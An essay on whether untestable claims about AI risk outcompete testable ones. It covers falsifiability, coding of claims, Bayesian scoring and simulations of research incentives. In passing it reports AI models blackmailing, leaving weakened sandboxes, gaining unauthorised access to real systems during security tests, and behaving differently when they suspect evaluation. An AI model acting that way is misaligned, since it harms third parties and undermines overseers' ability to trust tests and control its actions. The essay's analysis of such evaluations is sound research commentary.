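# Do Untestable Claims Win in AI Safety Debates? How to Find Out, and Which Rules Reward Testable Ones

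## The hypothesis and the terms needed to examine it

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI from doing serious harm. Much of the debate in both fields is about superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes the best humans at practically every mental task. Some researchers expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, while others expect ordinary trial-and-error engineering to keep it safe. Nobody has built one, so neither group can check its prediction by observation.

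This has produced a complaint about how people in the field argue. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that if the best-known theory of catastrophe makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no result anyone could obtain today would count against it. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and are a party to the dispute, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. They were criticizing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee today's language models and have since responded to each awkward piece of evidence by saying that their theory allowed for it all along.

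That is an accusation against two people. The general hypothesis behind it is that untestable claims about AI risk do better than testable ones, because the people who make them never have to admit error. A testable claim, in the sense used from here on, names an observation, obtainable by a stated time, that would count against it. "Do better" needs splitting up:

- Spread: more people read, repeat, cite or adopt untestable claims.
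- Survival: untestable claims keep more of their adherents after evidence that seems to count against them.
- Credit: the authors of untestable claims get more of the citations, votes, money, jobs and reputation that the community gives out.

Any of these could hold without the others. A forecast that fails spectacularly may spread widely because people enjoy sharing it. A doctrine can survive for decades among forty people. A research group can get a large grant for work that hardly anyone reads. The "because" in the hypothesis is a further claim, and probably the hardest to establish. Predictions of extinction might spread because they are frightening, because Yudkowsky is a good writer, or because they are correct, since an untestable claim can still be true.

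### The forums, the institute and the money

Much of the debate takes place on three linked websites. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for people who want to reason better, and AI has always been one of its main subjects. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The weighted sum of the votes on a post or comment is its karma, and an author's karma is the total for everything they have written. Votes from users with more karma count for more. The site asks people to vote up whatever they want to see more of, which is different from voting on whether it is true. Since 2022, readers have been able to show separately that they agree with a comment.

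The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team opened in 2018, is the narrower venue for researchers. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Everything they post also appears on LessWrong, and they can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum, which has its own karma score. The FAQ describes the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet agreed on its problems and methods. It presents instant publication with ratings by many readers as a better fit for such a field than journals, so votes on the forum serve some of the functions of peer review.

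An early poll gives some evidence of what those readers wanted, though it covered only 34 users. They scored new theoretical alignment research at 4.4 out of 5 and new machine-learning research at 4.2. They gave 2.2 to typical forecasting of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work) that had no special bearing on alignment. They evidently had little interest in dated predictions for their own sake. But they scored experiments almost as high as theory, which the hypothesis would not lead us to expect.

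The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. It also has weighted votes, and its users disagree about them. In a 2025 debate on the forum, *Vote power should scale with karma*, one defender argued that the weighting keeps moderation sustainable and that people with high karma mostly have good taste in content. The same person thought it could go wrong if high-karma users came to represent an old orthodoxy that newcomers wanted to leave behind. Weighted voting matters for the credit part of the hypothesis because it gives people who have already earned credit a larger say in who earns it next.

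Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent many years on the mathematics of alignment. It now has one team for communications and one for governance, both working towards an international halt to the race for superintelligence. MIRI (2025) says that the book's thesis is not hyperbole: "The default outcome is lethal". It adds that people can still prevent the machine from coming into existence. In December 2025 the institute held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI later reported that small donors gave $1.8 million and matching funds added $1.6 million.

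Those are modest sums by the standards of the field. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on course for 2026. Most of the money comes from one partner, Good Ventures. The staff also advise dozens of other funders, some with billions to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Their view of good work therefore influences much more than their own grants. There are also smaller funds, such as one described in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. If confident, untestable warnings reliably attracted money, one might expect MIRI to be richer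 than this, though it is only one organisation and has had other income.

The AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, employ many alignment researchers, and their shares are becoming a source of grants. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI went public. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) expected the two listings to create the largest charities in the world. Anthropic has since listed. It has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Only some of this money will go to AI safety, but it will soon bring a great deal of new credit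 into the field, and people will have to decide what kind of claim earns it.

### Sounding sure and being checkable

People who complain about untestable claims often conflate confidence and testability, but a claim can have either property without the other. A hedged claim expresses doubt or leaves room for exceptions, and a confident claim does neither.

| | Testable | Untestable, or very hard to test |
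|---|---|---|
| Confident | "Language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5." (Barnett and colleagues) | "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die." (Yudkowsky and Soares) |
| Hedged | "There is a 20% chance that by the end of 2033 an AI system will run for a month on servers it has broken into." | "Advanced AI may eventually pose a grave threat to society." |

The claim "everyone will die if this is built" sounds very confident and is refutable in principle, but nobody can say when to expect a refutation. It is conditional, so it cannot fail until somebody builds the thing, and it gives no date. If it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. It would be refuted if a superintelligence existed and people went on living, but a believer could answer that the machine is not superintelligent yet or is waiting to act. Yudkowsky and Soares already argue that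 a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Someone who expects the same technical progress with a happy ending will also predict much the same observations until the last step. How much such practical limits should count against a claim is a separate question.

The 2033 forecast is very uncertain, but evidence can still count against it. Suppose a rival forecaster gives the same event a 2% chance instead of 20%. If the event happens, that favours the 20% forecast by ten to one (0.20 divided by 0.02). If 2034 arrives without it, that favours the 2% forecast, but only by about 1.2 to one (0.98 divided by 0.80). We can learn a good deal about a person's judgement from a few dozen such forecasts, but little from one. These comparisons depend on resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true.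 Here they would have to specify what counts as breaking in and who certifies the month.

Putting a percentage on a claim is not enough to make it testable. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom), the probability a person gives to AI wiping out humanity, with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. "My P(doom) is 20%", with no date, belongs in the bottom right of the table. Adding "by 2033" helps only partly, because people could confirm in 2034 that extinction had not happened, but nobody would be alive to confirm that it had. The forecast in the table is therefore about a break-in, which people could check whether or not it happened.

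The same tests apply to people who do not expect catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues also write that AI will pass through intermediate levels of power, during which people can observe problems and correct course. This prediction is as confident as anything in the book they attack, but it has no date, and it is hard to say what would refute it short of a disaster. Their claim about GPT-1 and GPT-5 is testable, since anyone with access to both models can give them the same instructions and count how often each complies. But GPT-1 was not trained to follow instructions, so the claim was unlikely to fail the test.

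To isolate the effect of testability, a researcher has to compare claims in the same row of the table, where confidence is the same. A researcher who finds that "everyone will die" gets more readers than "20% by 2033" cannot tell whether confidence or testability drew the readers, because the two claims differ in both.

### Popper and the risky prediction

The idea that a good claim should risk being shown wrong comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, Popper (1962) recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. By that theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares commit a crime, while a man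 who dies trying to save the child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend by a calculable amount, and photographs taken during an eclipse could have shown that it did not. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that might well have failed, and that some theories are riskier than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also wanted people to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He allowed that in practice a single contrary result rarely settles the matter, and that an unscientific theory may still be enlightening.

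Something close to the Adler case has already happened in the AI debate. In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say we would expect this behaviour if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues see human drives in the same list, since humans also engage in blackmail and antisemitism. The two sides had not agreed in advance what an alien drive would look like, so each could treat the list as evidence for its own view.

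Two habits make this easier, and people can fall into both in good faith. Theory stretching means reading an ambiguous claim more broadly once new data arrive, so that it covers them. Post-hoc precision means reading such a claim more narrowly once the outcome is known, so that it seems to have predicted exactly what happened.

### Selection without a culprit

The hypothesis concerns cultural selection, a process in which some ideas become more common because of their features. This can happen whether or not anyone intends it, so the hypothesis does not accuse anybody of cheating. The process needs variation, transmission and differential success. Writers put the same worry in different ways, some with a date and some without. Readers pass these versions on in posts, courses and conversation. Some versions spread more than others or keep more of their adherents, and if the difference depends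 on a feature such as testability, that feature becomes more or less common over time.

Losing a few forecasters each year can shift a community toward undated warnings. In an invented example, 50 writers publish dated forecasts and 50 publish undated warnings. Each year, one in ten of the forecasters misses badly enough to stop writing, out of embarrassment or because readers drift away. The writers of undated warnings never visibly miss, so they all stay. After five years, about 30 forecasters remain, and the undated writers have grown from half of the community to 63%, even though nobody lied or chose vagueness as a tactic. A newcomer who learns to write by copying others will now copy the undated style more often than not.

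The same mechanism can instead make dated predictions more common, if readers are drawn to forecasters who get something right and forgive honest misses. Any community that votes and hands out grants almost certainly selects for some style of claim, but which style it favors is an empirical question.

That suggests an order of work. The first step is to classify claims as testable or untestable. The people classifying them should not know how popular each claim became, since anyone who already resents a famous claim will tend to find it vague. The second step is to build a model of the pressure that is simple enough to show when untestable claims should win, and so what data would contradict the hypothesis. The third is to measure spread and survival separately, on claims that match in confidence and subject. If testable claims do just as well in those comparisons, the complaint is wrong,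 at least about spread and survival. The last step is to choose rules for forums, journals and funders, because the remedy depends on which part of the hypothesis holds. If untestable claims survive longer but spread no faster, rechecking old posts would make sense, but changing how votes rank new ones would accomplish very little.

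## Deciding whether a claim can be tested

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new AI model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It also reported how often the model, when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

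Both statements are reassuring. But a sceptic who doubted the 3.1% would know what to do, which is to get hold of the scenarios, run the model again and count. A sceptic who doubted the "low" would hardly know where to start. Five questions bring out the difference, and a reader can put them to any claim about AI:

1. Observable: what would somebody see if the claim were wrong?
2. Date: by when would they see it?
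3. Threshold: how much of it would they have to see?
4. Judge: who decides, and from what records?
5. Probability: how likely does each side think the observation is?

A claim with no observable or no date is untestable as worded. If the threshold or the judge is missing, people can argue about the result afterwards. We can use each side's probabilities to judge how informative a result would be. If both sides expect the same result, the claim may be testable and still not help settle their disagreement.

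Judges are often not fully independent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text before METR approved it. A coder should record that Anthropic had this chance, though it doesn't make the summary wrong.

The coder should also judge each claim as published, without improving the wording. It is easy to fill in a missing date, and people probably do so more readily for claims they like. Any improved version should go in a separate column, with a note of what the coder added. Two people should code each claim independently.

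### Clear enough to code

Some claims cannot be tested yet because readers cannot agree on what they mean. In 2023, three social scientists published six questions for finding ambiguities in a theory. The questions were written for their own disciplines, but they are also easy to apply to AI safety. The AI examples here are invented.

| Question | What a "no" might look like in an AI claim |
|---|---|
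| Does the author define every term? | "Superintelligence", with no way to tell whether a system is one |
| Does the author specify how the terms relate? | "Capability and alignment are linked", with no word on which affects which |
| Does the author state every assumption? | A safety argument that silently assumes models behave the same in tests and in use |
| Has anyone formalised the theory? | An argument in prose, with no equations or program from which others could derive predictions |
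| Is the scope clear? | "AI cannot plan", with no mention of which systems or tasks |
| Is the theory the same from paper to paper? | "Transformative AI" with one meaning in 2022 and another in 2026 |

The three scientists applied their six questions to a hypothesis, published in a prominent journal, that groups get better results when their members stand out as individuals than when they blend in. The answer to all six was no. For instance, a sports team can count its wins, but the hypothesis gives no way to decide whether a company has better results if its profits rise while its employees grow miserable and leave. The scientists also suggested an easy way to measure a claim's ambiguity, which is to show it to several researchers and count how many different interpretations they give.

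A clear theory can still be untestable, or at least not meant for testing. Biologists have learned a lot from the Hawk-Dove model of animals that either fight or back down, though its inventors never intended anyone to test it directly. Vagueness is also normal in a young field, and alignment researchers call theirs pre-paradigmatic. The three scientists, who also modelled when vague work earns more credit than precise work, object to vagueness only when authors conceal it.

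### What a failed prediction refutes

Suppose that a claim passes all of this and the prediction fails. The claim may still survive, and sometimes it should. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that nobody tests a hypothesis by itself, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. To get a prediction, a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If H is the hypothesis, A the assumptions and O the expected observation, the logic runs:

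(H and A) implies O. O did not happen. Therefore H and A are not both true.

A failed prediction means that either the theory or an assumption used with it is wrong, but logic doesn't tell us which. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to its calculated position. Mercury's orbit didn't match predictions either, so they looked for another planet, which they named Vulcan. But Vulcan didn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's accounted for the orbit in 1915. Blaming an assumption was reasonable in both cases because astronomers could work out where to look for the missing planet. It becomes an evasion when the new assumption has no consequences that anyone could check.

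The sandbox figure depends on assumptions like these, including that Mythos 5.2 acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test. In a separate set of tests, Anthropic used readouts of the model's internal states to link a belief that it was being tested to some concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how this belief changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

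A pessimist can therefore dismiss the 3.1% by suggesting that the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Whether this explanation is a Neptune or a Vulcan depends on whether the pessimist will name a test of it. Researchers could suppress the internal signal that goes with suspecting a test, run the same scenarios again, and compare the rates. If the rate jumped to 30%, the pessimist would have been right. If it stayed near 3%, the explanation would be much less plausible, though someone could still question whether the suppression had worked.

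Another assumption is that somebody notices when things go wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, so the July count had proved wrong by September. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. The new count is better, but it depends on Claude reviewing Claude transcripts reliably.

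### Tests that nobody can run, or should

Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. For most of the century in between, the prediction was testable in principle but not in practice. A coder should give claims like this their own label and record what is missing, such as a bigger detector or an AI system that nobody has built. The coder should also date the label, because it can change as technology improves.

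Claims about extinction have a worse problem, because a direct test could kill everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine a hypothesis they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. The original Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The extinction version holds that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme," leads to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but observe that nobody should test it by experiment unless already confident it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any danger there is.

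That leaves theory, so Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model would need to contain. In their first example, Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. We can't use a model in which the Moon stands still to check whether Bob is right, because it leaves out the motion he is worried about. They then apply the same reasoning to a standard argument for extinction, deriving from each premise something that a useful model has to include.

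| Premise | What the model must include | A model that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values exactly, because ideas like "happiness" are hard to ground in physics | "Human", "harm" and the like must not be basic building blocks | A game with one action called "help" and another called "harm" |
| An AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource | The AI can modify or dismantle nearly everything | Virtual-conference software full of inert furniture |
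| Enough disruption kills everybody, because people depend on their bodies and environment | Some outcomes stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful AI | At least one way round them: other agents, copies of itself, tampering, or something the designers did not foresee | A model of the Earth inside Minecraft |

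Whatever the argument, a model must meet two more requirements. Its designers must at least have tried to represent reality, and a team of outstanding experts must be able to find near-optimal strategies for the AI and prove that they are near-optimal. Nobody can solve the real world this way, though it meets every condition in the table, while the toy problems and forms of poker that can be solved lack most of them. Since each condition makes a model more complicated, the three suspect that a model with all of them would be too hard to analyse. Extinction by AI might then be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real.

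The last step is a conjecture. They show that the conditions are separate and that familiar models lack some of them, but they do not prove that every solvable model must lack at least one. If the conjecture is true, it weakens optimists' arguments as much as pessimists'. A proof that a simple agent stays obedient in a toy world shows little if the agent had no way to disobey.

They also mention a way round the problem, which is studying the parts separately. The argument needs all four premises, so good evidence against any one of them would defeat it, though the hypothesis might still be true for other reasons. Researchers can already check whether AI systems exploit badly written goals, and the sandbox test is a small test of the premise about restrictions. Nobody can yet check how the parts would combine in a far more capable system.

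### Unfalsifiable, false and overconfident

Defenders of claims like these often reply that "unfalsifiable" does not mean "false", which is logically correct. When we can't test a claim directly, testing its components can be enough. Nobody will run an experiment to see whether an all-out nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, but we have good reason to believe it would, because people have measured nuclear explosions and know what they do to buildings and bodies.

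Some people argue that untestability can never count against a claim. They reason that if no observation bears on a claim, none bears on its denial either, and it would be absurd to hold this against both. This argument works only when no observation could count for or against the claim. No number of failed searches can refute "There is a black swan somewhere," but a single sighting would prove it and refute its denial.

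The wording of a claim can also be evidence of how strong its author's case is. Suppose that people with a weak case leave out the date 80% of the time, and people with a strong case 40% of the time. A missing date is then twice as likely when the case is weak. But if nobody could honestly give a date on that subject, both figures are 100% and the omission isn't evidence either way. Vagueness should therefore count against an author only if somebody with good evidence could have been more precise.

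None of this shows that anyone should be confident in an untestable claim, and here the defenders' reply is much weaker. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for how far evidence should move us between two theories:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under theory 1 ÷ probability of the evidence under theory 2)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence was equally probable under both theories, the ratio is one and the odds don't change. If no observation bears on a claim, someone who is 95% sure of it must have another basis for that confidence, such as an argument with well-tested premises. The critic is entitled to ask about those premises.

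The rule also penalises theories that allow any outcome. Three people might forecast Mythos 5.2's sandbox result before the test. One thinks Anthropic has fixed the problem, and another thinks more capable models will relapse. The third has a theory that fits any outcome, so has to spread the probability about evenly.

| Share of scenarios in which the model uses outside files or credentials | "Fixed" | "Relapse" | "Anything could happen" |
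|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 80% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% to 20% | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| Over 20% | 5% | 60% | 33% |

Suppose we start by giving each theory a one-in-three chance of being true. The result is 3.1%, which falls in the top row. "Fixed" rises to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10 + 0.34), or 65%, and "Relapse" drops to 8%. "Anything could happen" drops from 33% to 27%, even though its proponent can truthfully say that the result was consistent with it. This theory would have ended at 34% if the rate had been over 20%. It does best in the middle row, where it reaches 42% because both of the bolder theories predicted that result poorly.

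So the accommodating theory never gains much but never collapses, while each of its rivals risks falling below 10%. A community would see how little the theory had gained if it kept score this way, but not if it remembered only spectacular failures, because the theory would never have had one.

Theory stretching shows up here as a column of probabilities that adds up to more than 100%. After seeing a low rate, the third forecaster might say the theory had always strongly implied one, with a probability of about 80%, but the same person would have said the same about a high rate. If the theory "strongly implied" all three outcomes, its column would add up to 240%. Writing the numbers down in advance prevents this.

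### Five claims, coded

The five claims below come from both sides of the debate. Three are from Anthropic and are broadly reassuring. One is from Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who is very worried about AI, and one is Extinction-level Goodhart's Law.

| Claim | Observable | Date | Threshold | Judge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is "low" | Catastrophic harm by a misaligned model | None | None | Anthropic | Untestable as worded |
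| Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios | The count, on a rerun | Available now | 3.1% | Anthropic, or anyone with the scenarios | Testable |
| AI has not doubled Anthropic's pace of development | The pace, compared with an estimate of the pace without AI | September 2026 | Twofold, sustained | Anthropic | Testable, with disputable terms |
| Some future model will bring a "step change" in biology | A jump in what teams achieve with the model | None | None | "We" | Untestable as worded |
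| Almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in extinction | Human extinction | None | "The extreme" | Nobody left | The test would be the catastrophe |

The "low" rating is harder to code than it looks in the table, because it has changed in response to evidence. In August, Anthropic raised it from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But neither rating comes with a probability, and under the company's definition, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a misaligned computation "need not be observable". Even with a probability attached, the rating could take years to test. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe per year and a critic put it at 10%, a year without a catastrophe would favour Anthropic's estimate by 0.99 to 0.90, a ratio of 1.1. It would take about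 seven such years to double the odds in favour of Anthropic's estimate.

The argument behind the rating is easier to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks it into eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight unnoticed. Researchers can test this by asking models to hide their reasoning or disguise their actions and counting how often monitors catch them. Outsiders can also judge the reasoning when they cannot test the conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier case that the risk from automated research was "very low" and found that the company had not adequately supported it.

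The 3.1% is the most testable of the five, but what it supports depends on which model it is compared with. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios on each model, Mythos 5.2 would have gone outside the sandbox in 31 of them, Opus 5.5 in 33 and Mythos 5 in 390. Chance could easily explain the difference between 31 and 33, but not between 31 and 390. It is less clear how the figure bears on the risk rating. Anthropic's August report, which covered Mythos 5, also rated the risk as "low", so the rating stayed the same while the measured rate fell twelvefold. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the rating concerns catastrophe, and that most of these escapes were not catastrophic. But in that case the 3.1% isn't strong support for the "low" rating either.

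The claim about pace comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which reports that internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This claim has a specific threshold and could have turned out false. The words "sustained" and "AI-attributable" make it hard to test, though, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that about six weeks later METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at roughly 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is above or below two. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated its threshold for automated research as crossed.

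A coder should also note which version of the threshold applied, because Anthropic had revised this one by August. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading AI company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will move the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects these companies to act on an obvious danger that their written rules missed. If he is right, a published threshold is a poor guide to when a company will act, and the company has not written down the observation that would change its mind.

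Mowshowitz's own forecast concerns an exercise in which teams of experts worked on biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders gave none of the reports more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that this is no cause for alarm yet, but writes that "at some point, with some model," people will notice a step change. He also complains that Anthropic has not said what higher number would have triggered its next biology threshold. The complaint is fair, but his forecast doesn't say what number would count as a step change either.

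His forecast is easy to make testable, because the exercise already produces scores. A coder might write, "By the end of 2027, graders will give at least one report in this exercise 7 out of 10 for feasibility." If Mowshowitz put that at 60% and Anthropic at 20%, a yes would favour him by three to one, and a no would favour Anthropic by two to one (0.80 divided by 0.40). He might reject the wording, but that would also be informative, since he would have to explain what he had meant.

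Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is hard to repair in this way. Kovarik and colleagues left it loosely defined on purpose, and it applies only in the limit of extreme optimisation, so a believer could always say that an AI had not yet pursued its goal far enough. Kovarik and colleagues also mention a stronger, quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause harm and how that depends on the goal. Other researchers have already measured how much damage optimising an imperfect target does in one machine-learning system. A coder could work with a claim like that, but extending the measurements to extinction would require most of the auxiliary assumptions again.

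## Modelling why untestable claims might win

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) try to explain why scientists keep using weak methods despite decades of warnings. Across 44 reviews of social and behavioural science research from 1960 to 2011, they found that studies had, on average, a 24% chance of detecting a small, real effect, and that this chance did not improve over the period. They argue that careers depend on publications, and that quick, careless studies yield more of them. Laboratories that publish a lot train more students and attract more imitators, so their methods spread even if every scientist is honest.

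To check this reasoning, they simulated 100 laboratories. In each round, a laboratory may test a hypothesis. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals accept new findings only when the result is positive. Laboratories differ in effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. More effort means fewer false positives (results that support a false hypothesis) but slower work. At the end of each round, one of the older laboratories closes. The most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories then founds a new one, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes.

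The simulation's formulas make carelessness very profitable. If a laboratory detects 80% of true effects, its false-positive rate is 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2 × effort), and its chance of starting a study in any round is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort). That gives these figures for the starting level of effort and the minimum:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started in 100 rounds | 62 | 100 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 5% | 67% |
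| Papers published in 100 rounds | 8 | 68 |
| Share of those papers that are wrong | 36% | 88% |

Effort duly collapsed over a million rounds, although no laboratory ever decided to cut corners.

Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories check each other's work, but effort still fell. A replication (a repeat of a published study) earned half as much as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Making half of all studies replications slowed the decline, but effort eventually reached its minimum. Unless somebody checks every paper, a few careless laboratories escape detection, and those few publish the most and train the most students.

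Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a programming error that had stopped a laboratory's own replication rate from affecting its success. In the corrected version, laboratories switch almost entirely to replications for a while, because journals always accept them and careless ones are quick to do. The laboratories then return to careless new research, so the final result is the same as in the original. In a separate simulation, in *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure*, careless and unethical groups did best in a field where 80% of positive results were false, but diligent research lost ground even where only 25% were.

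The real data fit this account only loosely. Methods get worse in the simulation, but in real studies they were already weak in 1960 and stayed weak. They may have reached their lowest point before the reviews began, or selection may have had little effect on them.

The decline isn't inevitable. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let effort improve a laboratory's choice of hypotheses as well as its tests. In their model, 1% of the hypotheses a lazy laboratory picks are true, while a laboratory that works hard on theory can get close to 25%. Effort rose in their simulations, and false positives fell to nearly the minimum possible. A laboratory that slackened picked worse hypotheses, which its tests were still strict enough to reject, so it published less. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every laboratory the 25% hypotheses regardless of effort, effort fell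 again. Even when effort did improve the choice of hypotheses, a field that started out careless enough could stay that way. For AI safety, the equivalent question is whether hard thinking makes people's testable predictions come true noticeably more often, because if it doesn't, they have little reason to do it.

All these simulations are about false claims that another laboratory could expose by repeating the study. Researchers who make untestable claims never run that risk, so we need a different model for those claims.

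### When vagueness pays

In *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* (2023), Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino, who also wrote the six questions about ambiguity, model researchers who choose between precise and vague work.

A precise researcher makes clear predictions and gets a useful result a proportion p of the time. Each success earns 1 unit of credit and each failure earns nothing, so the average is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The work costs time and money, which they write as cL (L for low ambiguity). A vague researcher never clearly fails. Vague work earns an average credit of q, which is less than a precise success but more than a precise failure, and it costs cH (H for high ambiguity). They assume that precision is the more expensive, so cL is greater than cH. The payoffs are:

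precise work: p − cL

vague work: q − cH

Precise work does better than vague work only if p − cL > q − cH. Rearranged, this is p − q > cL − cH, so the extra credit for precision must exceed the extra effort it takes. Vague work can therefore win even in a community that gives precise work more credit.

Suppose precise work succeeds 60% of the time and costs 0.30, while vague work earns 0.45 and costs 0.10.

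| | Precise work | Vague work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | Vague |
| Vague work earns 0.10 less credit | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 | Precise |
| Precise work costs 0.10 less | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | Precise |

The small difference of 0.05 in the first row compounds if newcomers copy each style in proportion to its payoff. The ratio of vague to precise researchers is then multiplied by 0.35 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.17, each round. If 10% are vague at the start, 49% are vague after 14 rounds, 53% after 15 and 92% after 30. If the community cuts q to 0.35 at round 15, the ratio is instead multiplied by 0.25 ÷ 0.30 each round, and the share of vague researchers falls back below 10% after 13 more rounds.

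The direction of change is more trustworthy than the speed. If everyone also earned a salary worth 1 unit whatever they wrote, the two payoffs would be 1.30 and 1.35, and the vague style would take 59 rounds to reach a majority. It's also unclear what a round would be in AI safety, though it might be a year's intake of new researchers.

Averages leave out risk, which matters most to beginners. With a 40% failure rate, about one precise researcher in 16 gets nothing from their first three projects and may not get to do a fourth, while a vague researcher gets 0.45 from every project.

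### Where the credit for vague work comes from

In this example, readers give vague work three quarters of the credit that precise work earns on average. Some readers may like untestable beliefs, a preference psychologists have studied in experiments. An author can also earn credit by reinterpreting a claim once evidence arrives.

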